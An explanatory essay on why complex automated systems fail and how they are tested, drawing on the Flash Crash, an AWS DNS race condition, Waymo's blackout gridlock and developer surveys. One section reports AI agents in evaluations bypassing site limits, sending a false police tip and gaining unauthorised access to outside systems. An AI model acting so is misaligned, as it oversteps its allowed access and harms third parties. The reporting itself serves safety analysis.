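The CFTC's *STAFF REPORT ON MAY 6, 2010 MARKET EVENTS* lists the investigations by staff of two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Traders were already nervous that day about Greek government debt, and buyers were becoming scarce. Much of the action took place in the E-Mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The staff's final report, together with press accounts, gives this order of events:

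1. At 2:32 p.m., a fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it already held. The press later identified the company as Waddell & Reed. The program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts that the whole market had traded in the previous minute, whatever the price and however long it took.
2. High-frequency traders bought some of these contracts. Their programs hold a position only briefly, so within minutes they were trying to sell the contracts again.
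3. From 2:41 to the end of 2:44, the combined selling pushed the E-Mini down by about 3%. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, bought the cheap contracts and sold shares at the same time, which carried the fall into the stock market.
4. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, there were so few other buyers that the high-frequency traders mostly sold to one another. They traded more than 27,000 contracts in those 14 seconds and ended up holding only about 200 more than before.
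5. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price soon began to recover.
6. Many firms' programs had meanwhile stopped trading in individual shares because prices were moving so sharply. Orders then met "stub quotes", placeholder offers at prices where nobody expects to trade. Some shares changed hands for a cent and others for $100,000. By 3:00, most were back at normal prices.

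The selling program set its pace by trading volume, which is a poor sign of demand when traders are passing the same contracts around. Suppose that other business in the E-Mini comes to 10,000 contracts a minute, and that each contract the program sells changes hands *r* times, counting the program's own sale, before it reaches somebody who keeps it. The total volume per minute, *V*, then settles where

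V = 10,000 + r × 0.09 × V

If every contract goes straight to a lasting buyer, *r* is 1, the volume is about 11,000 contracts a minute and the program sells about 990. If each contract changes hands ten times, the volume gradually rises to 100,000 and the program sells 9,000 a minute, although there are no new lasting buyers. If *r* is above about 11, the volume keeps rising and the program sells faster and faster until it has nothing left to sell.

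The real market was moving that way. High-frequency traders accounted for about 49% of E-Mini trading in those 14 seconds. If total trading had continued at the same pace for a full minute, volume would have been about 236,000 contracts, and 9% of that is more than a quarter of the fund company's order.

Almost every program behaved as its owner intended. The selling program followed its 9% rule, the high-frequency traders kept their holdings small, and the arbitrageurs kept prices in the two markets close together. Other programs stopped trading to protect their firms. The New York Stock Exchange's systems are a possible exception. According to one analysis, technical problems there delayed some price quotes by up to five minutes, while the time stamps on those quotes marked them as current.

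To find the problem in testing, the fund company would have needed simulated traders that bought small amounts, resold them quickly and stopped trading when prices moved sharply. It would also have needed a second market for the fall to spread to, and a large order on a bad day, because the same sale might well have gone through without trouble on an ordinary day. Running the program on recorded prices could not have revealed the problem, because recorded prices don't react to what the program sells.

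A much simpler test would have revealed part of the danger. If a tester had fed the program a price that fell by a tenth in five minutes, the program would have kept selling. But the tester would have needed an oracle that counted this as a failure, and could not have derived one from the program's specification, because its owner had chosen to ignore price.

### The dispute over the cause

Waddell & Reed denied that its sale was disruptive. In a statement in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*, the company said it believed it was one of 250 firms trading the E-Mini during the fall, and that the market normally absorbs trades of that size easily. It added that the E-Mini had risen during its sale, which suggested that the sale was not driving the price.

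That argument shows that the sale was not enough by itself to push the price down. But the program could still have contributed to the fall, because the same selling can do harm at 2:44, when hardly anyone wants to hold the contracts, even if it does none a few minutes later, when buyers have returned.

The role of the high-frequency traders is also disputed. The company that runs the Chicago Mercantile Exchange found no evidence that they contributed to the crash, and concluded that automated trading had helped to steady the market. According to a CFTC report from 2014, these traders were not the cause of the crash, but their insistence on trading at once, before anyone else could, added to it. The sequence of trades supports this view, since these firms first bought from the large seller and then competed with it for the few buyers left.

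In April 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from home in London, with fraud and market manipulation. He later pleaded guilty to spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel in order to give other traders a false impression of supply or demand. Shortly before the 2010 Flash Crash, he had placed about $200 million of orders betting that the market would fall, and replaced or modified them 19,000 times before cancelling them. The CFTC considered him "at least significantly responsible" for the imbalance of orders. The journalist John Bates replied that this was a little like blaming lightning for a fire.

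Bates has a point. Sarao had been trading this way since 2009, and funds often sell futures to protect their shares, so neither trigger reliably produces a crash. A tester who reproduced only the trigger would probably have seen no crash, while one who reproduced the shortage of lasting buyers could have tried several triggers and might have found that more than one worked. The economists Gao and Mizrach found breakdowns in market quality, including flash crashes, in every year from 1993 to 2011, which also suggests a weakness in the market that did not depend on one firm's program or one man's fake orders.

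### A race between Amazon's own processes

DynamoDB is a database service run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. Late on 19 October 2025, programs could no longer find it in the company's Northern Virginia region. Many other Amazon services depend on DynamoDB, and the disruption lasted more than 14 hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to a race condition among automated processes. Amazon owned and ran all of these processes, so this was a closed system. The case is evidence that concurrency alone can cause such a disruption, even when no new or unknown programs are involved.

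A program finds DynamoDB by looking up its name in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names into machine addresses. Many machines share the traffic for that name, and the list of their addresses has to change as machines fail or Amazon adds new ones. A process called the Planner regularly writes a new plan, which lists the machines and the share of traffic for each. Three other processes, called Enactors, copy the plans into the DNS. Each Enactor works independently so that updates continue if one fails. After applying a plan, an Enactor deletes any plans that are much older.

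The outage began as follows:

1. Enactor 1 took a plan, checked that it was newer than the one in use and began to apply it to a long list of names.
2. Enactor 1 ran into unusual delays and had to retry several updates. The Planner meanwhile wrote many newer plans.
3. Enactor 2 took one of the newer plans and quickly applied it to every name.
4. Enactor 2 began its clean-up. At the same time, Enactor 1 reached the name for DynamoDB in the region and replaced the new plan with its own old one.
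5. The clean-up deleted the old plan because of its age. That plan was now in use, so every address for the name disappeared.

The deletion also left the records in a state that prevented any Enactor from applying another plan, so people had to repair them manually. Amazon's engineers identified DNS as the source of the problem after 50 minutes and finished restoring all the addresses after 2 hours and 37 minutes.

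Each rule was reasonable on its own. Enactor 1's check gave the right answer at the moment it ran, and the clean-up correctly identified an old plan. Amazon had made each update a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all, so two Enactors could never leave a mixture of two plans in the DNS. But Enactor 1 ran its check only once, at the start and outside the transactions. The hospital's stock record went wrong in the same way, when a robot acted on a number that had since changed. Amazon could probably have prevented its failure either by repeating the check inside each transaction or by preventing the clean-up from deleting a plan in use.

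Amazon added the spare Enactors to make the system more reliable, but they also made the race condition possible because one Enactor could overtake another. With only one Enactor, a single crash would stop all updates.

A test could have revealed the fault only by running two Enactors and the clean-up together, delaying one Enactor for a long time after its check, and issuing a series of new plans during the delay. The oracle could have simply checked that the database's name always resolved to at least one address. Repeating an ordinary test would probably not have helped, because such a long delay was very unusual.

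A tester who controlled the order of events would have had a much better chance of finding the fault. It requires about three ordering constraints. Enactor 1 has to make its check before Enactor 2 applies the newer plan, then make its update after Enactor 2 has applied that plan but before the deletion. If the test has four processes and 100 relevant steps in total (a guess), probabilistic concurrency testing has at least a 1 in 40,000 chance per run of finding a fault that requires three ordering constraints. At ten runs a second, the tester would have a 95% chance of finding it within three and a half hours. The tester would also have to lower the age at which the clean-up deletes plans, so that the fault could occur within such a short run.

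### Why the recovery took almost twelve more hours

Restoring the addresses didn't end the outage, because other parts of Amazon's system had developed problems in the meantime. One part manages the physical servers on which customers rent computing capacity. It holds a lease on each server and renews it by checking the server's state every few minutes. These checks depend on DynamoDB, so leases gradually expired while the database was unreachable. A server without a lease cannot start new machines for customers.

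When the database came back, the manager tried to renew all the expired leases and became so overloaded that it stopped making progress. If a manager could renew 100 leases a second, divided its effort equally among the waiting servers and abandoned any attempt after five minutes, it would renew 20,000 leases in 200 seconds. With 60,000 servers waiting, every renewal would take ten minutes, so all the attempts would expire and the manager would start again without having renewed any. Amazon's engineers had no established procedure for this. After trying several remedies, they limited the incoming work and restarted some of the manager's computers, and about an hour and a quarter later every server had a lease again.

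New machines could then start, but another backlog delayed their network settings. A health checker, which takes faulty machines out of service, tested some of the new ones before their settings had arrived. It removed healthy machines, restored them when they passed the next check, and slowed down under the extra work. The delays triggered an automatic safeguard that took more working capacity out of service. The engineers ended this part of the problem by switching off the safeguard.

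The designers of Amazon's customer-support site had it bypass a subsystem that holds account information if that subsystem did not respond properly. During an outage, the subsystem did respond, but with invalid information, and the site locked out legitimate customers. Many tests would miss this failure, including one that simply switched the subsystem off.

Amazon promised to fix the race condition before restarting the Planner and Enactors, and to build a new test suite for lease recovery. These tests need an outage long enough for the leases to expire and a fleet large enough to overload the manager, because with a small fleet the manager would recover at once.

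### Robotaxis in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled hundreds of traffic signals, according to eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that 130,000 customers had no power at one point. Waymo had hundreds of driverless cars in the city.

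Waymo published its explanation in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where every driver stops and the first to arrive goes first. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation from Waymo's remote assistance system before it crosses. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but so many requested confirmation in a short time that a backlog built up, and some cars waited for answers on already congested streets.

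During a power outage in San Francisco, Waymo's driverless cars stalled in intersections and blocked main roads, and at least one city official accused them of impeding emergency vehicles, according to *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout* (Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell, 2025). *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) reported that other cars froze mid-ride. Human drivers were crowding into the same intersections, police officers were directing traffic by hand, and the city's emergency managers were advising people to stay at home. Waymo eventually paused the service, directed the cars to pull over, and brought them back to its depots in waves.

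Waymo regards the dark traffic signals as the main cause of the gridlock. This is plausible and consistent with the press reports, because a stopped car disrupts traffic most on a road that is already full.

The cars mostly followed their rules, and asking a person is a sensible precaution when a car cannot tell whether it is safe to cross. The remote assistance failed because too many cars needed it, as SiliconANGLE's *Waymo updates its fleet of driverless robotaxis* (2025) also explains. Suppose that the staff can answer 40 requests a minute. An outage that produces 30 requests a minute causes hardly any delay, but one that produces 60 leaves about 200 cars waiting after ten minutes, and the last of them will wait five minutes for an answer. Such queues give little warning because they stay short until requests exceed the staff's capacity. This fits Waymo's experience, since the confirmation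 requests it introduced during its early deployment had worked well in smaller outages.

Testing a single car could not have revealed the problem, because one car sent through 7,000 junctions with dark signals might have passed every time. A test that could reveal it needed hundreds of cars meeting dark signals within the same few hours, with their requests going to the actual staff or a realistic model of them. It also needed human drivers, because a driver stuck behind a stopped robotaxi may block the next junction and create more difficult situations for other robotaxis.

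However, the limit could have been estimated on paper, without a simulator, from the size of the fleet, how often a car requests help at a dark signal and how quickly the staff respond.

Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce requests for staff confirmation, but it also removes some human checks. The company therefore has to establish that the cars decide well enough in cases they used to refer to staff. The 7,000 crossings are only partial evidence, because staff had confirmed some of them.

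Reuters reported in *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2025) that two specialists in self-driving car safety, Missy Cummings and Philip Koopman, had called for additional permit requirements for fleets above a certain size. Operators would have to show that they can handle large-scale failures. Koopman described the power cut as "just a shot across the bow" compared with an earthquake. An earthquake could also damage roads and mobile networks, so some requests for help might never reach the staff.

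### Tests that affected real websites

These three failures happened in ordinary use, but a test can also do harm if the system being tested can act on the outside world. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which agents running on its Claude models took unintended actions on real websites. In some cases an agent worked around a restriction, and in others it submitted a sensitive form when it should not have. US federal, state and local government agencies ran some of the sites. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact. It notified the agencies and withheld the organisations' names, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

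One agent sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. According to Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026), a spam filter caught the tip before it reached detectives. *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026) reported that the police later met representatives of Anthropic. The harm stayed small because of the police's own filter, which the company did not control.

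In another test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on. The model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), so a single run would probably have shown nothing wrong.

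When testing the hospital robots, the tester decided what the environment contained, and the run stayed inside it. Neither is true when an agent has internet access, but a tester can restore both conditions by sealing the environment. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has cut live web access for its internal evaluations. The UK institute no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests.

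Testing on a sealed copy of the web has the same drawback as the mock corridor, because the copy doesn't change by itself and no strangers join it. The more faithfully a test reproduces an open system, the closer it comes to being a small deployment, and it may affect people who never agreed to take part.

### What failure reports leave out

Investigators study the failures that somebody noticed and considered important. AWS commits to publishing a summary when an event has broad and significant effects on customers, such as the failure of a large share of a service's infrastructure. It would not have to publish anything about a race condition that briefly emptied one minor record. A summary also gives no failure rate, because it covers the night when a delayed Enactor removed the addresses but omits the nights when an Enactor was late and nothing happened. Published cases may exaggerate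 the role of unlucky combinations, because safeguards stop many simpler faults before they cause an outage.

Hindsight also makes the missing test look easier to find than it was. A tester who lists 50 conditions that might matter, such as a slow process, a power cut or a shortage of buyers, has 19,600 ways to choose three of them, whereas an investigator starts with the failure and works backwards to the right three. A tester could find Amazon's race in three and a half hours only if they already knew which processes to put in the test and which setting to change.

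The accepted explanation of a failure may also change. CFTC and SEC staff released *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) twelve days after the flash crash, and warned that further analysis might substantially change the findings. The trading data they used was not standardised. Their final report followed in September, and the charges against Sarao came almost five years after the crash. Waymo published its explanation within three days of the power cut, so it is more like the preliminary findings than the final report.

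Operators usually hold most of the evidence. Waymo reported how many dark traffic signals its cars crossed, but not how many cars stopped, how long they waited or how many requests its staff received. Residents' videos show where the cars stood, but not why they stopped. Without the missing figures, nobody outside the company can check whether the backlog of requests explains all the stalled cars or only some of them.

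An operator can also overlook evidence in its own records. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents, found by searching about 141,000 transcripts, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security evaluations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of relevant transcripts that contained a fourth incident. Anthropic staff came across the set in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

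## What developers say about testing in practice

An investigation can show which test would have revealed a failure, but it seldom explains why nobody ran it. Researchers have asked developers about this in surveys and interviews. Robot builders often test on real machines because they find simulators unrealistic or too much work to set up. Builders of language-model agents mostly rely on people to check the results, and they keep their agents' tasks short. Few of the systems in these studies interact with other owners' agents, so the studies provide little evidence about systems that do.

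### Robotics developers

For *A Study on Challenges of Testing Robotic Systems* (2020), Afzal, Le Goues and colleagues interviewed 12 people from 11 companies and institutions, then dropped two who turned out not to work on robot software. Field testing, or running the whole robot in a place like the one where it will work, was common among the remaining ten. One engineer did it once or twice a week, and two others held field tests lasting a week or two after each development cycle. Few used simulation in their testing, although all ten knew its advantages. Five considered simulators too unrealistic for testing.

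By contrast, almost 85% of the 82 developers who completed a larger survey in November 2019 had tested in simulation (Afzal, Katz and colleagues, 2020, *A Study on the Challenges of Using Robotics Simulators for Testing*). The two results are compatible, because a developer who once tried a simulator counts in the survey even if they test mostly in the field. A survey about simulators also tends to attract people who use them, and all 82 respondents had used one.

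Automation was much less common. Of 69 respondents, 42 had tried to include simulation in automated tests, and 33 of those had run into difficulties. One had to connect a physical display to a server before the simulator would run properly. Of the 28 respondents who explained why they had once decided against simulation for a project, 15 cited a lack of time or resources and 15 cited a lack of realism (they could give more than one reason).

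Later studies suggest that the problems persist, but their samples are small. In *Thirty-One Challenges in Testing Automated Vehicles*, interviews with 13 experts showed that practitioners still had many unsolved problems with simulation. For *Runtime Verification and Field-based Testing for ROS-based Robotic Systems* (2024), researchers sent 1,032 emails and posted in a forum, and received 55 answers. *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025) includes a survey of eight engineers, all from the robot maker ANYbotics. These studies asked different questions from the 2020 survey, so they cannot show whether its percentages still hold.

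### Builders of language-model agents

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. They based their main results on the 86 survey responses about agents in production or pilot use. Respondents could name several ways of evaluating an agent:

| Method | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
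| People check the output | 74% |
| Another language model judges it | 52% |
| Fixed rules, such as whether a program compiles | 42% |
| Comparison with a trusted source or dataset | 39% |

Every interviewed team that used a language model as a judge also had people check answers. Typically, the judge scores each answer, and an expert reviews those with low scores. People also check a random sample of the rest, for example 5%, which catches only about one in 20 of the mistakes the judge misses.

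Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark, meaning a set of tasks with known correct answers. They relied on user feedback, monitoring, and trials that gave different users different versions. Benchmarks take a long time to build. One team spent months on its first 40 or so scenarios and another six months reaching about 100. Three teams tried to fit their agents into their existing automated test pipelines but struggled because the agents' behaviour varied and the output was hard to judge automatically.

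The percentages are imprecise. Every question was optional, and only 31 people answered the one about evaluation. Even with a random sample of that size, the true share that relies on people could be anywhere from about 55% to 88%. The sample was not random, because Pan and colleagues recruited through events and their own professional networks. They present their findings as qualitative evidence and advise against reading them as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The 74% also combines experts who test an agent during development with staff who approve its actions in use, so it does not show how much testing happens before deployment.

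Surveys by companies are larger, but the companies have a commercial interest in the subject. LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* reports that 89% of organisations have some way to observe what their agents do, while 52.4% run offline evaluations, which test an agent on prepared tasks outside live use. LangChain makes tools for both. *The 2026 State of AI Engineering* (Yaron, 2026), based on 1,048 responses to an investment firm's survey, found that evaluation increasingly limits what teams can build, even as they let agents change data as well as read it.

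For *Agentic AI in Industry*, Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners from 12 companies. They describe a similar obstacle, a "capability–deployment verification gap", in which companies have agents that can do more than anyone has been able to verify for production use.

### How developers limit an agent's freedom

In Pan and colleagues' survey, 68% of deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams also fixed the order of the main tasks. One agent that prepares requests for insurance approval always checks the patient's coverage, then whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then the risks. It chooses only how to carry out each task.

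Such limits greatly reduce the number of behaviours to test. An agent that chooses among five tools at each of ten steps can follow 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, sequences. If its developers divide the job into five tasks of two steps each, every task has 25 sequences, so 125 tests cover them all. This works only if a tester can check each task separately, but an early choice may cause trouble in a later task, as with the hospital robot's battery.

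Teams also limit the damage an agent can do. Six of the interviewed teams let their agents read data but not change it, and three used a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system. Another team gave its agent the same permissions as the person using it, but found that the agent could get around them when tools and documents had conflicting permissions.

Human approval works only if people look closely at what they approve. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) surveyed software practitioners who use AI assistants of this kind. About 31% reviewed changes step by step, while 52% checked the result once the agent had finished, which is too late to stop it from deleting a file. A quarter said their attention to permissions was limited or had declined over time.

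Pan and colleagues studied agents that had reached users, so their sample excludes projects that developers abandoned because they could not test them. Short, supervised tasks may be common in the sample partly because agents with more freedom were less likely to be deployed. Only about 7% of the deployed agents mainly served other software, and the rest served people, so the study offers little evidence on how developers test agents that interact with other agents.

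### Comparing the answers with the code

Developers may overstate how much they test, and they cannot report faults they have not noticed. Open-source projects provide a partial check, because anyone can read their tests. However, the surveys covered other projects, and volunteers built many of the open-source ones.

Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, examined 157 popular open-source agent projects. Of these, 87% had conventional software tests, and about half had evaluations, benchmarks or similar tests of the agent's choices. Only eight projects (5%) had tests for attacks such as prompt injection, in which text in a web page or file gives the agent instructions that its user never intended. This is a serious gap because an agent in an open system must be able to handle such messages from strangers.

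Limits on agents were much more common than tests of this kind. Among the 148 projects whose agents could run commands on a computer, 93% had some form of approval or authorisation and 70% had a sandbox. Dai and colleagues recorded whether a control existed but did not record whether it worked. They also found that a control on one route may not cover another. For example, an agent that needs permission to run a command directly might be able to run it through a plugin without asking.

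Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, examined the developers' tests for ten widely used agents. Each agent has a harness, the ordinary software around the model that interprets its replies and calls tools. The researchers concentrated on the parts of the harness that depend on the model's output. On average, the tests ran 44% of the lines in these parts. When the researchers inserted small artificial faults, the tests detected about a third of them.

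The model's non-determinism does not fully explain these results, because a tester can give the harness the same prepared reply every time. Coverage also varied widely between agents, from 5% of lines in RD-Agent to 93% in Kimi Code, so thorough tests are possible for at least some of them.

Better tools help too. Xiong and colleagues built a test generator that accounts for the data and conditions each part of a harness expects from the others. It found 122 bugs in the agents, 88 of them previously unknown, and developers have confirmed 69. On a set of 250 past bugs, it detected 43 and the best general-purpose generator detected two, so most of the bugs still went undetected.

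### Which levels of testing have tools

Researchers usually divide the testing of multi-agent systems into five levels, which Mohajeri Parizi, Sileno and van Engers describe in *Seamless Integration and Testing for MAS Engineering*. The paper reviews tools that are mainly for the first three levels.

| Level | What a test examines | Tools for traditional agents |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | One part of an agent, such as a plan | Ordinary test libraries and special tools for plans and goals |
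| Agent | One complete agent | Stand-in agents that send it messages and check its replies |
| Group | Messages and coordination between agents | The same libraries, and tests generated from design diagrams |
| Society | Emergent behaviour of the whole system | Mostly simulation, with checks written for each system |
| Acceptance | Whether the system meets its users' needs | The same methods as for other software |

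Society-level testing is the hardest to support with a general tool. A library can check whether an agent replied to a message, but somebody has to decide what counts as acceptable traffic or fair prices in each system.

*Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) reports that most tests of language-model agents are acceptance tests, in which a tester gives the agent a whole task and judges the result. These tests are easy to understand, but they are expensive to run and make it hard to tell which part failed. The article proposes also testing the agent's internal parts, as in ordinary software. Tools for testing at levels between these two are less developed. Xiong and colleagues found some of the larger gaps in test coverage in the code that coordinates agents, and *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) reports that no comprehensive framework yet handles non-determinism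 across models, tools, memory and the environment together.

### Why agent research was slow to reach industry

Companies had little reason to build testing tools for traditional agents, because few companies used the languages and methods of agent researchers. More than 100 researchers and engineers discussed why so few did at a conference in 2008, and Weyns, Parunak and Shehory (2009) summarised the discussion in *Introduction*. Researchers wanted to solve new scientific problems, whereas companies wanted products that were profitable and easy to use. Agent researchers had little contact with other software engineers, who rarely cited their work. Agent researchers had also produced many competing languages and tools, which were hard to combine with a company's existing software.

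Weyns and colleagues saw testing as part of the problem. They wrote that industry would not rely on a technology without a methodical way to ensure that it is dependable and meets its requirements. This is mainly their own diagnosis, since the article does not report how many companies had rejected agents or why.

Mohajeri Parizi and colleagues ran into the same problem when they tried to build part of a data-sharing system from goal-plan agents while coworkers built the rest with ordinary tools. They knew of Winikoff and Cranefield's warnings about testability but set them aside because they needed some way to test. They translated agent programs into Scala, a mainstream programming language, so that standard libraries can test the agents and a continuous-integration service can rerun the tests automatically after every change. Testers can also replace an agent's memory or communication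 channel with a controlled substitute.

Their example is a ring of agents that pass a number around. Each agent subtracts one and sends the result to its neighbour, and the agent that receives zero reports to a master agent. In a ring of four, if the first agent starts with 3, the fourth should report, which an ordinary test can check. But each agent fixes its neighbour at the start, so if the third agent leaves, the number never reaches the fourth and the master waits forever. The same tools could test that departure, but only if the tester included it, as with the train that left inside the tunnel.

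The approach makes tests easier to write and run, but it does not reduce the number of behaviours. Coverage is also hard to interpret, because the translated program contains many branches that the programmer did not write, which choose plans and handle failures.

Agents, mostly based on language models, have since spread through industry, and their builders again tend to avoid specialised platforms. Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, 17 had written their own agent software. They wanted control, simplicity and compliance with company security rules, which is largely what one would expect from the 2008 discussion.

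### Which obstacles come from the systems themselves

High costs, poor coordination between teams, and a culture that puts little value on testing are three of the nine challenges in the 2020 robotics interviews. These three do not come from the system itself, because they would not remain if teams had ample money, skilled staff and good tools. Two engineers were under pressure from sponsors and clients to deliver quickly instead of writing tests. A manager found it cheaper to pay an intern to test robots by hand than to build a camera system to do it automatically.

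Developers' inexperience may also be a temporary obstacle to testing language-model agents. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) surveyed 145 developers, fewer than half of whom had worked on such agents for at least a year.

Two of the nine challenges, unpredictable situations and complex environments, come from the systems themselves. One team learned only in the field that some of its robot's hardware produced unexpected sensor data at −30°C. A cold chamber would have revealed the fault, but only if someone had thought to test at that temperature. The insurance agent's builders may learn that a decision was wrong only when a patient's approval is late or the company loses money, and adding staff cannot make those consequences appear sooner.

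The other four challenges are mixed. They are the effort of preparing a robot for testing, problems integrating software with hardware, distrust of simulators, and the lack of an oracle. Better instruments, for example, can measure more exactly what a robot did, but they don't help a tester decide whether strange behaviour in a new situation was a mistake or a sensible response.

The interviews cannot show which of these obstacles lets the most faults through. Interviewers often stop when more interviews produce no new themes, as *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) did after 20 participants. This is a reasonable way to list problems, but it does not measure how common or serious each one is.

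None of the nine challenges concerns an unknown machine arriving from another owner. In the closest case, an engineer who had to write tests involving another company's component had the component itself but no documentation.

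## Designs that reduce what must be tested before deployment

Developers of language-model agents make testing manageable by restricting what each agent may do, but they can restrict only their own agents. For systems in which agents with different owners interact, researchers have proposed specifying what messages must contain, penalising bad behaviour, giving every device the same carefully chosen rule, and checking the system while it runs. Each design replaces part of the testing with a smaller task but relies on cooperation or information that an open system may not provide.

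### Protocols based on information

An interaction protocol is a set of rules for the messages that agents exchange. Traditional protocols fix the order of the messages, for example that the buyer makes a request, the seller ships and the buyer then pays. An information-based protocol instead specifies what each message contains and what its sender must already know. Chopra, Christie and Singh (2025), in *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols*, give an example with three messages:

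| Message | Sender | What the sender must know | What the sender adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Buyer | Nothing | Order number, item |
| Shipment | Seller | Order number, item | Shipping status |
| Payment | Buyer | Order number, item | Amount paid |

An agent may send a message once it knows everything in the third column and nothing in the fourth. The buyer may therefore pay right after its request or wait for the goods. If the network delivers the payment before the request, the seller can still ship at once because the payment includes the order number and the item. A duplicate message does no harm because it adds no information. *An Evaluation of Communication Protocol Languages for Engineering Multiagent Systems* (2019) notes that protocols of this type need no guarantee about the order in which messages arrive.

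Each of the three messages is sent and received, so a run has six events, which can occur in 12 orders. Which order occurs does not affect whether the sale can be completed, so a verification tool called Tango checks only one. By Tango's definitions, this protocol is safe, because no run can give the same piece of information two values, and live, because every run can reach completion.

Chopra and colleagues then introduced a fault by making the shipment message add the amount paid instead of the shipping status. The tool found, in under two milliseconds per check, that the protocol was neither safe nor live. It was unsafe because the buyer and the seller could act at the same moment and record different amounts. It was not live because no message supplied the shipping status, so no order could be completed. An ordinary test could easily miss the conflicting amounts, because they appear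 only if each agent acts before it hears from the other.

The saving is much greater in larger protocols. In Singh and Christie's *Tango*, dropping the orders that make no difference reduced the number of paths through a healthcare protocol for ordering laboratory tests from 17,814 to 14, and the checking time from 71 seconds to 0.08. *Tango* uses a purchase that the buyer can cancel to show which orders the tool has to keep. Order matters there because the seller may not ship after receiving the cancellation, and the buyer may not cancel after receiving the goods. Testers use the same partial-order reduction on programs, but here the tool can read from the protocol which events interfere with one another.

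A safe and live protocol may still not do what the parties want. In *Requirement Patterns for Engineering Multiagent Interaction Protocols*, Chopra, Christie and Singh checked 11 requirements against a sale protocol for a buyer, a seller, a bank and a shipper, which has 639 possible runs. The protocol failed two requirements because it never allowed delivery before payment and it let the seller withdraw an offer that the buyer had already rejected. The researchers considered the second failure harmless. The checks took 14 to 44 milliseconds each and less than a third of a second in total, so a marketplace could repeat them whenever it changed its rules.

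### From a correct protocol to correct agents

A correct protocol is of little use if the agents do not follow it. *Kiko* (Christie, Singh and Chopra, 2023) places an adapter between each agent's decision-making program and the network. The adapter gives the agent a partly completed copy of every message it may currently send. The agent completes the ones it wants to send, and the adapter checks them before sending anything. If a faulty program tries to accept and reject the same quote, the adapter sends neither message. Christie and colleagues proved that a system of such agents can reach only states that the protocol allows, whatever the agents decide.

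The proof assumes that all the agents use the adapter, but a stranger's agent may not. However, the adapter also discards incoming messages that contradict information its own agent already has.

The adapter does not check whether a decision is sensible. In one example, the buyer accepts any price below 20. If the programmer had typed 2,000 by mistake, the buyer would overpay while still following the protocol. Someone still has to test each agent's decisions, but can do so one agent at a time against the messages the protocol allows.

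A protocol also cannot make anyone act. Tango's liveness check assumes that the network loses no messages, and it shows only that the agents can finish if they choose to. A seller that has shipped the goods cannot tell whether the payment is late or the buyer never sent it. The 2025 toolsuite lets the seller send reminders, for example once a day up to five times, but after the fifth the seller still cannot tell, like the signal controller waiting for a train that has left the system.

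Similar guarantees are possible for language-model agents. In *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*, Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026) describe all of a team's messages in one specification and generate each agent's program from it. The generated programs cannot deadlock (all end up waiting for one another), whatever the language models answer.

A message in the right form can still have the wrong content. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that meaning can drift as language-model agents pass messages on, without an obvious error at any step. "Before the patient's next dose" could become "this afternoon" and then "today", and a check of the message's form would accept all three.

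Recent work has made protocols easier to adopt. With Chopra, Christie and Singh's *Peach* (2026), the same decision-making program can run over direct messages or a shared database. The protocol also specifies who has the final say on each piece of information, so if a buyer and a seller both name a price at the same time, the seller's price can prevail.

### Norms and institutions

An adapter that blocks forbidden messages still cannot force a seller to deliver. For such cases, a system can use norms, which are rules that agents can break. An institution publishes the norms, watches for violations and responds to them. It only needs to observe the agents' actions, so it can govern agents whose code it cannot inspect.

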